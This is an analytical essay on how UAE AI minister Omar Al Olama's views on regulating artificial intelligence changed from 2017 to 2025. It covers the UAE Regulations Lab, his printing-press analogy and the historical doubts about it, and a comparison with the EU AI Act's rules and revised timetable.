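# Omar Al Olama's views on how to regulate artificial intelligence

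## His post and his views before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the minister of state for artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He took the post in October 2017, aged 27, and was the first such minister in any country. He has a business degree from the American University of Dubai and had worked on long-range plans in the Future Department of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, according to the UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. His portfolio expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work. In 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office, and a World Economic Forum profile, *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, lists him as director general of the Dubai Crown Prince's Office as well.

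His post carries less power over rules than its title suggests. The UAE government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO* lists his official duties as putting AI to work in government, enlarging the digital economy and making the country a reference for remote work, but does not list issuing regulations. The UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, for which he wrote the foreword, describes his office as brokering partnerships and helping other ministries. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which has federal and local members and oversees the strategy. The council "will propose policies", according to the National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Guide*, but someone else has to adopt them.

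Federal rules come from the President, who issues decree-laws with the Cabinet's approval, or from the Cabinet itself, whose resolutions the prime minister signs. The emirates also have their own regulators, such as Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority. Al Olama holds a Cabinet-level post and has worked close to the prime minister since 2023, so he may have considerable informal influence, though it is hard to judge from outside. When he explains how governments should regulate AI, he is giving a view he can argue for among colleagues, not describing what the UAE's rules require.

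### One law or many

A *horizontal law* is a single law that covers AI across all sectors, as the European Union's AI Act does. *Use-case regulation* sets rules for a particular application of AI, such as self-driving cars. For example, the makers of a driverless taxi and of a program that reads chest X-rays would both be subject to the same horizontal law. With use-case regulation, the transport authority would write rules for the taxi and the health ministry would write rules for the X-ray program, and the two sets of rules may have nothing in common.

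A horizontal law handles unforeseen products better because it can apply to them from the first day. Its weakness is that the same wording has to suit uses as different as transport and medicine. Use-case rules can fit each hazard closely, but a new product may have no rules until a ministry writes them.

The UAE has tried to shorten that wait. Its officials often talk about *agile regulation*, meaning rules that a government issues quickly, tries out and revises as the technology changes. They also run *regulatory sandboxes*, which let firms test products under supervision, with some rules relaxed or temporary, before the government writes permanent ones.

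### The case for adopting AI

Hours after taking his oath in 2017, Al Olama told a panel in Abu Dhabi that people saw AI as either utopia or dystopia, while the AI that existed was "very narrow". According to The National, he said that threats to mankind like those Stephen Hawking had predicted were "still a long time away", and that AI could meanwhile help with climate change. For the next five years he spoke of AI mostly as something a country might adopt too slowly. In his foreword to the national strategy, which the Cabinet approved in April 2019, he wrote that being the most prepared country meant "proactively changing the world first", not only passing laws in response to events.

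His favourite evidence was the printing press. On 28 September 2019, in an interview for Al-Monitor's *UAE minister draws on the past to seize possibilities of AI future*, he said that the Middle East had failed to adopt the press in the 16th century and had lost two centuries of economic development. He concluded that the UAE had to lead in AI and that only "fear of ambiguity, fear of the future" could stop it. He told the story again that November at an event in Dubai, as the Swiss business school IMD reported in *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future* (2019). This time he dated the mistake to 1455 and said the press had been banned because people feared false copies of religious texts.

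He began with the printing press again in an interview with Oxford Business Group, *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*. The interview is not dated by day or month, but it appears in *The Report: Abu Dhabi 2020*, in a chapter that mentions the Covid-19 outbreak (Oxford Business Group, 2020). The heading gives him the title he received in July 2020, so the interview was probably published in the second half of that year. He may have given his answers earlier, since they do not mention the pandemic.

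In all three tellings, he uses the story to argue for adoption. But the story centers on a ban, so it could equally support an argument about regulation. By November 2023 he was using it to warn against overregulation, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*.

He acknowledged that AI could cause harm. At the IMD event, he said that hundreds of thousands of people would lose their jobs if countries deployed it only for economic gain. In April 2022 he told reporters in Dubai that the UAE wanted a "responsible" rollout that would not harm future generations, according to the Taipei Times (2022). When Oxford Business Group asked him about privacy, he said the country must focus on "sectors and applications that do not infringe on human rights".

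That answer is the closest he came in these years to his later position, because it sorts AI by what people do with it. But he was talking about where to deploy AI, not what the law should cover, and he did not say who decides whether an application infringes on anyone's rights. That question mattered in the UAE. The Taipei Times noted concern about the country's high level of surveillance, and the *AI Guide*, which has a foreword by Al Olama, lists predictive policing in Abu Dhabi among the useful things that AI already did there.

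Al Olama thought bad policy came mainly from ignorance. He told the IMD audience that policymakers had to understand AI before they designed rules for it, and that the UAE was training 100 officials. By 2022 he was calling the graduates of such training "our AI army". They had learned to tell good deployments from bad ones and to remove bias, and he thought the training also took away people's natural fear of what they don't understand. This view has some merit, but it treats caution as a lack of knowledge. An official may understand a system very well and still want to forbid it because of who would be harmed.

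### Laws that a government can take back

He gave his fullest account of how to make rules on 29 March 2022, in an interview with the American newspaper Deseret News (2022) at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He said companies flock to governments that embrace them, so a government that regulates through penalties will lose them to places that offer incentives. He argued that governments have to move at least as fast as the trends, and that they should stop treating legislation as sacred, because it is "not the word of God". If a law stops making sense after three weeks or three years, he said, a minister should have the courage to say so and change it.

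His example was the UAE's data protection bill. The government first drafted an outline with companies that had already paid millions of dollars to analyse privacy laws around the world. It then published an open call asking the public what was missing. Al Olama presented this as pragmatism and saw no downside to that kind of dialogue. It surely saved the drafters some work, but it also let firms that the law would bind help shape the outline before the public had a say.

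Asked about misinformation in the same interview, he said that recommendation algorithms can shut people in an echo chamber, and that the results "can take generations to reverse". His remedy for a bad law was to correct it later. This works well when a mistake is easy to undo, but it does little for a harm that lasts for generations, because the damage is done before officials revise the rule. He proposed constant dialogue during deployment to catch such effects, but did not say what a government should do if they are caught too late.

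His remarks on defence have even less to do with rules. He made them at a defence conference some time after July 2020, and Warner reported them in *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI*. He argued that as machines produce more of a nation's wealth, defending them becomes as critical as defending lives. He warned that staff who do not understand a system will meet "black swan events" that hurt people, that thin data leads to poor decisions, and that imported AI may contain a back door. He also said that a city cannot sensibly spend $200,000 on stopping a drone that costs $1,000. He proposes no limit in the report on what an AI weapon may do. The report attributes the principle that a human must decide on every launch to Eric Papin of the French shipbuilder Naval Group.

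By 2022 Al Olama already held many of his later views, including impatience with slow legislation, the belief that fear comes from not understanding, and support for international cooperation. The national strategy describes his office working with France towards an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, which would lay a framework for "future regulation". The same passage refers to regulating AI as if it were one thing. He had not yet argued that AI is too varied for a single law, and he did not mention general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, in either of his spring 2022 interviews. He also said little about holding AI companies to account.

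### The Regulations Lab

When Deseret News asked about agility, Al Olama pointed to "the reg lab", the UAE Regulations Lab (RegLab), which is the federal government's regulatory sandbox. He also discussed it briefly in the Oxford Business Group interview, but said little else about sandboxes in these years. President Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan issued the lab's legal basis, the UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (2018), on a proposal from the minister of Cabinet affairs. The decree-law lets the Cabinet license a project that uses AI or other new technology when no UAE legislation regulates it, and temporarily exempt the project from federal laws that obstruct it. The stated purpose is to prepare legislation for the activity.

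The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019 Organizing the Issuance of Temporary Licenses* (2019) sets out the procedure. Any person or company may apply. The applicant sends the Lab proof that the project is feasible, a study of its effects on society, the economy and the environment, a plan for managing its risks, and a work plan that describes the test environment. The applicant also promises in writing to obey the Lab's conditions.

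The Lab, which is part of the Cabinet's General Secretariat, checks the file and weighs the project's importance to the state. If it is satisfied, it sends the Cabinet a recommendation that sets out the risks, the views of the government bodies concerned, any guarantees the applicant should give, and the federal laws from which the project needs an exemption. If the Cabinet approves, the Lab issues the licence. The Lab also sets how long the project may run and what would end the licence early.

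During the test, every UAE law still applies except those the licence names. The licensee alone is responsible to third parties, even after the licence ends. On paper, this means the public does not pay for any harm the test causes, but a small start-up might not be able to pay for it, which is presumably why the Lab can demand guarantees.

The resolution is least detailed on what happens when a licence expires. The Lab must propose legislation, and according to the UAE government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*, the last step is an impact assessment that recommends the regulation required. But the resolution sets no deadline for the Cabinet to act on a proposal and doesn't require the test results to be published. It also contains no six-month term, although Al Olama told Oxford Business Group that officials check after six months whether to go ahead or start again, and gave six months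 as an example to Deseret News.

More importantly, his description differs from the legal text on what expires. He spoke of launching legislation with an expiry date, for self-driving cars for example, and then bringing everyone back together to decide whether to keep it. Under the resolution, only an individual applicant's licence expires. A temporary law would bind every maker of self-driving cars, so officials could see how the whole industry behaves under it. With a temporary licence, they watch one firm before any general rule is made.

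RegLab gave the American delivery company UPS a temporary licence to test electric aircraft that take off vertically. The government's sandbox page also lists a licence for an electric cargo aircraft in March 2023. The two entries probably describe the same project, since a later official list, in UAE Legislation's *The UAE Regulations Lab Committee Discusses Various Aspects of Legislation* (2024), has only one such aircraft, the ALIA 250. That list comes from a committee that the Cabinet set up in 2024 to steer RegLab. In October of that year the committee reported that it had reviewed the cargo plane among the projects of the "past phase". Neither official account mentions a permanent rule for electric cargo aircraft that resulted from the test, or identifies the laws that the licence suspended. Al Olama is not one of the committee's ten members, but the executive director of his office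 is.

Self-driving cars, Al Olama's own example, were regulated in the reverse of the order he had described, with lasting rules coming before the national test licence. On 3 July 2023 the Cabinet allowed the Chinese company WeRide to test its vehicles on the country's roads, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet approves testing of self-driving vehicles on its roads* (2023). Nagraj (2023), in *UAE pushes ahead with autonomous vehicle adoption*, called this a preliminary national licence, and the government counts a self-driving test among RegLab's licences without naming the holder. Earlier that year, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is both prime minister and ruler of Dubai, had announced laws that put such cars under the Roads and Transport Authority and made owners pay for all damage from accidents, Just Auto reported. In September 2025 the Dubai authority issued its own test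 permits, as the Dubai Media Office announced in *RTA Grants First Autonomous Driving Test Permits*, and WeRide was among the companies that received one.

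## After ChatGPT: regulate the uses, not the technology, 2023 to early 2024

Within a year of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Al Olama was making a new argument, that governments cannot regulate AI as such and so should regulate its uses. He put it most bluntly at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI on 11 October 2023. "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," he said, adding that anyone who claimed they could was out of their mind, according to Cabral, in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. He said AI is "not one tool or capability", and that a self-driving car needs very different governance from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. But "we can govern the use cases", he said, according to *UAE Calls for Global Consensus on AI Governance*, a Business Wire press release about the talk.

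Step by step, the argument is:

1. AI is a collection of different technologies, such as self-driving cars, large language models and computer vision systems, which interpret images.
2. These technologies need very different rules.
3. So no government can write one set of rules that works for AI as a whole.
4. A government can write rules for each use of AI.
5. Governments should therefore regulate the uses and stop trying to regulate the technology.

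Al Olama has a good case against identical requirements for every AI system, because AI products differ in ways that matter. A rule about braking distances, for example, is useless for a chatbot. That doesn't mean a single horizontal law must fail. One statute can set different requirements for different products, and some duties, such as reporting serious accidents, make sense for nearly all of them.

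His examples also don't divide AI by use, since they include both driving, which is a use, and computer vision, a technique that self-driving cars rely on. Fast Company Middle East's *Gen AI is not a silver bullet to society's problems* reports that he wanted AI governed in separate "verticals", meaning industry sectors, and that he counted large language models among them. But lawyers, doctors and schoolchildren can all use the same language model, so a rule for language models regulates a technology. This difficulty grew once the EU wrote rules for general-purpose models.

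In November 2023 he gave Al-Monitor a more careful version, calling it a non-starter to try "regulating everything that has the word AI in it". This is easier to defend, because a law that depends on the label would burden a harmless spam filter and miss a dangerous program that nobody calls AI. But a lawmaker could accept the point and still pass one law that exempts the spam filter.

In the Dubai talk he also compared AI to electricity. Fast Company Middle East gives the comparison one sentence and doesn't explain his reasoning, but he presumably meant that governments have separate safety rules for kettles and for trains. Governments also regulate electricity itself, though. They license power stations and require grid operators to keep the supply steady, whatever customers plug in. Al Olama used this oversight to explain why his own post exists. In a Fortune podcast interview, *Insight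 from the UAE’s minister for A.I* (2023), he said that countries appointed energy ministers to oversee the production and distribution of electricity once the economy depended on it. The nearest thing in AI to a power station is a company that trains a large model and supplies it to others, so the comparison supports rules for those companies as well as for the people who use their models.

### From acting alone to a global treaty

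Al Olama told TIME in a September 2023 interview, *Omar Al Olama*, that he had at first thought the UAE could govern AI on its own. He was now "100% certain" that nobody could do so "on an island", and he wanted a global, non-political treaty that included everyone.

He also wanted a body like the United Nations, in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would work out where the frontier of research was and what AI could do. He worried that bad actors are always more agile than governments. He cited a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly affected the American stock market a couple of months earlier, and asked what would happen if someone coordinated such a campaign and most people believed it.

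In the same interview he called it "very healthy" that the EU, the United States and China were taking different approaches to regulation. He said no one would get it right the first time, and other countries could copy what worked. The UAE would contribute by letting companies deploy AI under supervision and sharing the findings. This position is compatible with a treaty that sets a few common limits and leaves the rest to each country.

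But he also said that AI affects countries differently, which leaves less for a treaty to cover. He expected self-driving cars to do more good than harm in the UAE, where the infrastructure is new, and contrasted this with a country that has over a million truck drivers. He thought the urgent problem for countries with upcoming elections was language models that spread misinformation. He did not tell TIME what the treaty should contain.

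By October he wanted faster action. In Dubai he said that waiting 20 years to govern AI would probably be "too late", according to Cabral. He urged countries to reach a consensus sooner than they had on the Paris climate agreement. In the same talk he said both that nobody can govern AI and that waiting to govern it would be a catastrophe. The two statements are compatible if he meant that governments must hurry to regulate the uses of AI, which a treaty could do, for instance by banning faked videos of election candidates.

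His scientific body is harder to reconcile with regulating only uses, because a body that tracks capabilities studies the technology before anyone has put it to a particular use. He could reply that monitoring is not regulation, but governments would want the information in order to act on it. If the scientists found that a new model could help an amateur shut down a power grid, a government that regulates only uses would have to wait until someone tried it or else make rules about the model. Al Olama did not say which he would choose. He did say in Dubai that the range of dangers was too enormous to pinpoint, which is a problem for any scheme in which officials must identify a use before they can write rules for it.

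He developed the climate comparison in the Fortune podcast. AI and climate change both cross borders, he said, both get harder to deal with the longer governments delay, and few people have the expertise to help with either. The comparison is a good argument for cooperation, but it doesn't support regulating AI by its uses. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a hospital or a casino, so governments can limit the gas itself.

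### The printing press again

On 28 November 2023, at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama used his printing press story to argue against *overregulation*, his word for rules that do more harm by holding back progress than they prevent. Fortune included the passage in its podcast. He said the Middle East was far ahead of the world from 813 to 1550 and fell behind because it banned the press for 200 years, or 189 "to be specific". Hetzner dates the ban to 1515, under the Ottoman sultan Selim I.

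In his telling, three groups persuaded the sultan. The calligraphers wanted him to protect their jobs. Religious scholars warned that people would print false versions of the Qur'an, which he likened to misinformation today. The sultan's top advisers said that nobody knew what the technology would do, so it was better to ban it, watch what happened to other societies and then reconsider. Al Olama said that policymakers now face very similar worries about AI.

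Al Olama thought governments should take those worries seriously. He told the forum that they must not let companies sacrifice the public for progress, and proposed to "reskill, retool, and retire" workers. This meant training some for new jobs, giving others the tools to do their present jobs with AI, and offering early retirement to people too old to retrain. He also told Fortune that every government official should be at five on a scale from one (most pessimistic) to ten (most optimistic). That is sensible advice about temperament, but it can't settle a policy question, because an official who stayed at five despite evidence that a system was very dangerous would be making a mistake.

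### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

The ban may never have happened. The historian Kathryn Schwartz concludes in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the available sources do not support the idea, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). She argues that early modern European scholars came up with the claim while trying to explain why the Ottomans did not print, which they took as a sign of inadequacy.

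Ann Blair (2023), Schwartz's former teacher, has retraced her search. Other writers had mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III told his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books, including books in Arabic. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul. Schwartz traced the other two to André Thevet, a French priest who wrote in a 1584 book that Bayezid II and his son Selim I had forbidden printed books on pain of death. Thevet offered no evidence, and although he had travelled in the region, he knew no Arabic.

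The dates make Thevet's story even less likely. He put Bayezid's decree in 1483, but according to Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, the sultan received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence that year. Ten years later, Jewish immigrants set up a press in the city without any specific permission. Leber concludes that the authorities never prohibited printing or the import of printed books, and that demand was low enough for imports to meet it.

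Other scholars think there was a narrower restriction. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, agrees that nobody has found the decrees in the archives, but cites several people who wrote that Jewish printers in Istanbul could not use Arabic type. They include the French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was there in the 1540s, and a Jewish book collector, who explained in 1634 that he would have to print the Arabic part of a book in Hebrew letters "because the Turks do not want it". Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, also doubt the famous decree, but infer a severe restriction from the promise in the 1727 licence that printing will be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden".

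After reading Schwartz, the blogger Pearse updated his post *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009) and decided that there was "plainly a ban in practical effect". This inference is weaker than it looks, because Muslims would also have had no presses if few of them wanted printed books, and there is good evidence that few did. Sabev cites a French scholar who saw an Istanbul bookseller fail for a long time to sell a printed copy of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, though handwritten copies cost far more. A press in Rome had printed the book in 1593, and an 18th-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies in a palace in Florence.

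The Ottomans probably restricted printing in Arabic type for at least some of this period, but there is no good evidence for the general ban that Al Olama describes. His figure of 189 years, counted back from the licence of 1727, gives a start date of 1538, which matches neither of the supposed decrees.

Al Olama's point about jobs has more support. Pearse quotes Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among the Ottomans as a prisoner of war and wrote that the Turks were reluctant to print because they did not want to deprive Constantinople's some 90,000 copyists of their living. But Marsigli denied that printing was illegal, and he was writing long after Selim I. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that calligraphers and religious scholars later helped to build Ottoman printing, and that scholars revived Müteferrika's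 press after his death. Her evidence comes from the 18th and 19th centuries, so it can't rule out earlier opposition.

### From a ban to milder rules

Even if Selim I had banned the press, his ban would be weak evidence about milder rules, because forbidding a technology loses all its benefits, while requiring a safety test takes some time and money. Europe is a better guide to moderate regulation, since printing spread there despite restrictions. Coşgel and colleagues note that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press in that city for 20 years, and that the Catholic Church restricted Protestant tracts.

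The restriction the Ottomans most likely imposed poses another problem for Al Olama, because it resembled use-case regulation. Jews and Armenians could print in their own alphabets, but printing in Arabic type was not allowed. Coşgel and colleagues explain this with a model in which a ruler takes a share of what society produces. A new technology increases the total, but some uses may weaken the ruler's authority and reduce his share. He allows every use if each raises his revenue, allows only some if the most productive ones would weaken his authority too much, and bans the technology if even modest uses would. In their account, the sultans feared that printed books would weaken the religious scholars, whose support helped the sultans collect taxes.

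The model depends on assumptions about motives that are hard to check. But if it is right, ignorance was not the problem, since Coşgel and colleagues say the sultans knew well what printing was doing in Europe. It would also mean that a government can choose which uses to forbid to protect itself, and Al Olama's argument does nothing to prevent this.

The 1727 licence is the closest thing in this history to a moderate rule. It let Müteferrika print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy, but not on religious law or theology, and it appointed scholars to oversee the proofreading. That was a reasonable answer to the fear of false texts. The fear had some basis, since Sabev reports that a Qur'an printed in Venice in 1537–1538 contained many errors.

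Yet printing did not expand quickly after the licence. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, it began in earnest in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire only in the 19th century. Low demand may be the reason. But Leber points out that the city's religious communities mainly wanted religious books, and the licence excluded those for Muslims. If that exclusion held printing back, it would be better evidence for Al Olama than the ban, because it would show that a limited rule did lasting damage.

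### Understand first, then regulate

Two months later, in his TIME article *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), he warned about too little regulation. He recalled that governments had tightened nuclear safety guidelines only after Chernobyl, and standardised air traffic control language only after two jumbo jets collided in Tenerife in 1977. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI catastrophe to regulate it," he wrote. His examples of such a catastrophe were rogue AI that paralyses critical infrastructure, convincing deepfakes that destroy trust in information, and cyber threats that kill many people. In 2017 he had said that threats to mankind were still a long time away.

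However, he rejected "thousand-page policy documents" and criticised any AI act that takes effect only years later, probably with the EU's in mind. He called instead for "universal basic laws for AI", as simple as the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Under that law, he wrote, an AI with two critically ill patients and the resources to treat only one would leave the decision to a human.

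That is a sensible outcome, but it does not follow from Asimov's law. One patient will go untreated whatever the AI does, so it cannot obey the law. Al Olama was relying on a different principle, that humans should make life-and-death decisions. That principle needs details too, such as how much time the doctor gets and whether she may simply accept the machine's recommendation.

Universal laws for AI are also hard to reconcile with "you can't govern AI", since a rule against harming humans would apply to both self-driving cars and chatbots. He seems to have settled on a few principles for all AI, with more specific legislation built on them. This is more plausible than what he said in Dubai, but it means giving up the claim that only uses can be regulated. Even his examples of specific legislation included the carbon footprint of computing, which is unrelated to what the computing is used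 for.

He wanted officials to learn about AI before any of this. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said that countries cannot regulate AI in silos, but that officials need to educate themselves before they collaborate, according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. He said "certain players", whom the article does not identify, were approaching the matter "with ignorance". He told Fortune that the UAE had by then sent more than 400 senior officials on an eight-month course with the University of Oxford.

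Training officials is useful, but requiring it before they regulate conflicts with his own warning about delay. AI changes so quickly that officials will never finish learning about it, and he did not say how much they need to know before they start. They can also learn things from regulating that no course could teach them, for example by requiring companies to report accidents and share their test results.

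## His approach beside the EU AI Act, 2024 and 2025

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Al Olama has said almost nothing in public about the Act. In 2023 he called it "very healthy" that the EU, the United States and China were regulating differently, and in January 2024 he criticised a slow AI act, probably the EU's. He has not set out how his approach differs from the EU's, so any comparison has to rely on the laws themselves and his general remarks about regulation.

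### For regulation, against overregulation

In February 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Al Olama at a summit in Dubai that the UAE could become the world's "regulatory sandbox" and later lead on global rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI*). Al Olama said it was something "we are going to push for", according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*. Trying out a rule on a small scale is sensible, but Altman was not a neutral adviser on where to write the rules, because he was looking for investors in the region and the rules would apply to his company.

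By October Al Olama sounded more worried. He told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that governments could not wait for AI "to get out of hand", Alomar reports in *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*. He said social media was already a problem in 2007 or 2008, but governments were only now discussing solutions, after it had affected politics and mental health. He wanted rules that anticipate problems and asked the media to keep AI in the public mind so that governments could do more.

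This is a good argument for acting early, but it fits badly with regulating only how AI is used. Much of the harm he had in mind comes from how platforms choose what to show people, and in 2022 he had blamed those choices for echo chambers. A rule about those choices has to apply to the company that designs the system, regardless of what its users do with it.

Six months later, on 21 April 2025, he told an audience in Dubai that the world's conversations about AI were all about innovation and regulation, and that the UAE had adopted a third idea, acceleration, as its ethos, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* (2025). He added that the country should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation. But the new measure he announced was about adoption, with the government to rate every department on how well it used AI, according to Alomar's *UAE to evaluate government departments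 on AI use, minister says* (2025).

Two days later he called himself "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" and warned against over-regulating AI, according to *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* (Abbas, 2025). This position commits him to very little, since hardly anyone favours unnecessary rules. Deciding which rules are necessary is the hard part, and he offered an example from history to address this.

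Al Olama cited a 19th-century British law that made someone walk in front of each vehicle with a red flag. He said that cars could fill Britain's roads only after the government removed it. This is a better example than the Ottoman printing ban, because the law really existed and restricted a technology without forbidding it. However, it was a use-case rule. Parliament passed it in 1865 for steam engines on roads, about 20 years before the first petrol cars, and it became a problem when it also applied to cars, which Parliament had not imagined. Parliament exempted light cars from the rule in 1896 but kept a speed limit, and in 1903 it added number plates and driving licences.

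In November 2025, Al Olama told a summit in Abu Dhabi that people would trust AI only if they understood that it was there to serve them, according to Badam's *Goal of AI should be to improve quality of life*. The EU expects rules to create that trust. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, defended the Act on those grounds in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), calling its rules "guardrails". People need both that understanding and rules. Al Olama's model of good AI in April was the smart gates at Dubai's airports, which he praised as "AI that you don't feel". The gates may well be popular, but travellers who do not notice a system cannot ask how it uses images of their faces.

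His last major appearance of the year was in December at the BRIDGE Summit, a media event in Abu Dhabi. In a session titled "Order and Oversight in a World Run by Code", he called the UAE's way of making AI policy proactive and exceptional, according to *BRIDGE Summit 2025* (Lacsina, 2025). He said that government and companies set the framework together and that AI should understand local cultures and values. But most of his warnings were about companies that adopt AI too slowly, which he expected more technologically advanced rivals to absorb.

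### What the Act requires

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, is broad enough to include a spam filter. But most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, and it imposes almost none on spam filters, so it doesn't do what Al Olama described to Al-Monitor (2023) as trying to "boil the ocean".

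The EU AI Act bans using AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, to build face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, or, with narrow exceptions, to read the emotions of employees and pupils. It also bans some kinds of social scoring.

A *high-risk system* is one that has a listed use, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or policing, or that belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift. The maker has to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Before selling the system, the maker has to show that it meets these requirements.

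The Act sets transparency duties for some systems that are not high-risk. People must be able to tell that a chatbot is a machine, companies that offer image or text generators must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them.

The duties for a *general-purpose model* apply whatever people use it for. Its provider must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model is an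 exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%, though for smaller companies it is the lower of the two amounts. Foreign companies have to comply if they sell AI systems in the EU, so an Emirati chatbot on sale in France falls under the Act.

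The Act also requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Companies in these sandboxes remain liable for any damage, as they do under the UAE's Regulations Lab, but the European sandboxes mainly offer supervision and advice rather than exemptions from the law.

### A timetable that slipped

The high-risk rules should have started to apply in August 2026. In June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, as recorded in European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the reasons. Technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main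 dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output by generators already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes |
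| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Al Olama wrote in TIME that an act with such a delay was "not a benchmark for agility nor effectiveness", and he was right about the high-risk rules. They will start to apply up to four years after the Act entered into force, and they will not cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly or it is intended for public authorities. But the bans applied after only six months, and the duties on models after a year. The high-risk rules are late largely because nobody had finished the technical standards, and a transport or health ministry that wrote its own AI rules would need standards too.

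The EU also revised much of the Act before it applied. In 2022 he had recommended that ministers have the courage to change a law that isn't working. Some of the changes moved towards his position. The Omnibus takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and leaves it to machinery law, an arrangement it calls "a sectoral approach". It also lets the Commission switch off particular requirements for other products if their own safety laws protect people equally well.

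The EU and Al Olama disagree less about regulating uses of AI than his slogans suggest, since the Act's bans and high-risk list mostly regulate uses. But he has not proposed a single binding law for the UAE that would put those rules under common definitions and fines, or legal duties there for general-purpose models.

### The UAE's binding and voluntary rules

The UAE's general document on AI is the Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, which Al Olama's office published in 2024. Its twelve principles apply to every kind of AI and cover matters such as safety, bias, privacy and human oversight. The charter isn't binding. It creates no penalties, and no regulator can enforce it. In April 2025 Dubai announced an AI policy for its government entities, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025).

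The binding rule that most resembles the EU's is Regulation 10 of the data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial laws. Since September 2023, it has covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. Firms must tell people when they use such a system and must design it to be fair, transparent and secure. High-risk processing has stricter conditions, including an officer responsible for the system. The regulation applies across sectors, but only to personal data and only in this free zone. It suggests that UAE regulators can write common rules for AI when they want to.

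Al Olama's government has also had to decide what counts as AI. According to Alomar, he said in his speech of 21 April 2025 that the government had classified 325 companies to clarify "what is real AI and what is not". Certifying suppliers is much easier than regulating them, but it also requires a definition of AI.

Other binding laws apply to online conduct whether or not it involves AI, including the federal cybercrime law of 2021, the media rules and a law on children's digital safety that took effect in January 2026. With this approach, the government doesn't have to write a new law for each technology, but a company has to work out which of many laws apply, and the answer may change between emirates and free zones. According to Axios, Brunner also argued for the Act on the grounds that it is the same in every member state, while American rules differ from state to state.

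### A taxi, a chatbot and a deepfake

Both systems regulate a self-driving taxi mainly through transport law. Under Dubai's 2023 law, the car must be licensed and insured, pass a technical inspection and be able to read road signs. In the EU, only a few articles of the amended Act apply to cars. The EU says its vehicle law will eventually include safety requirements that match the Act's.

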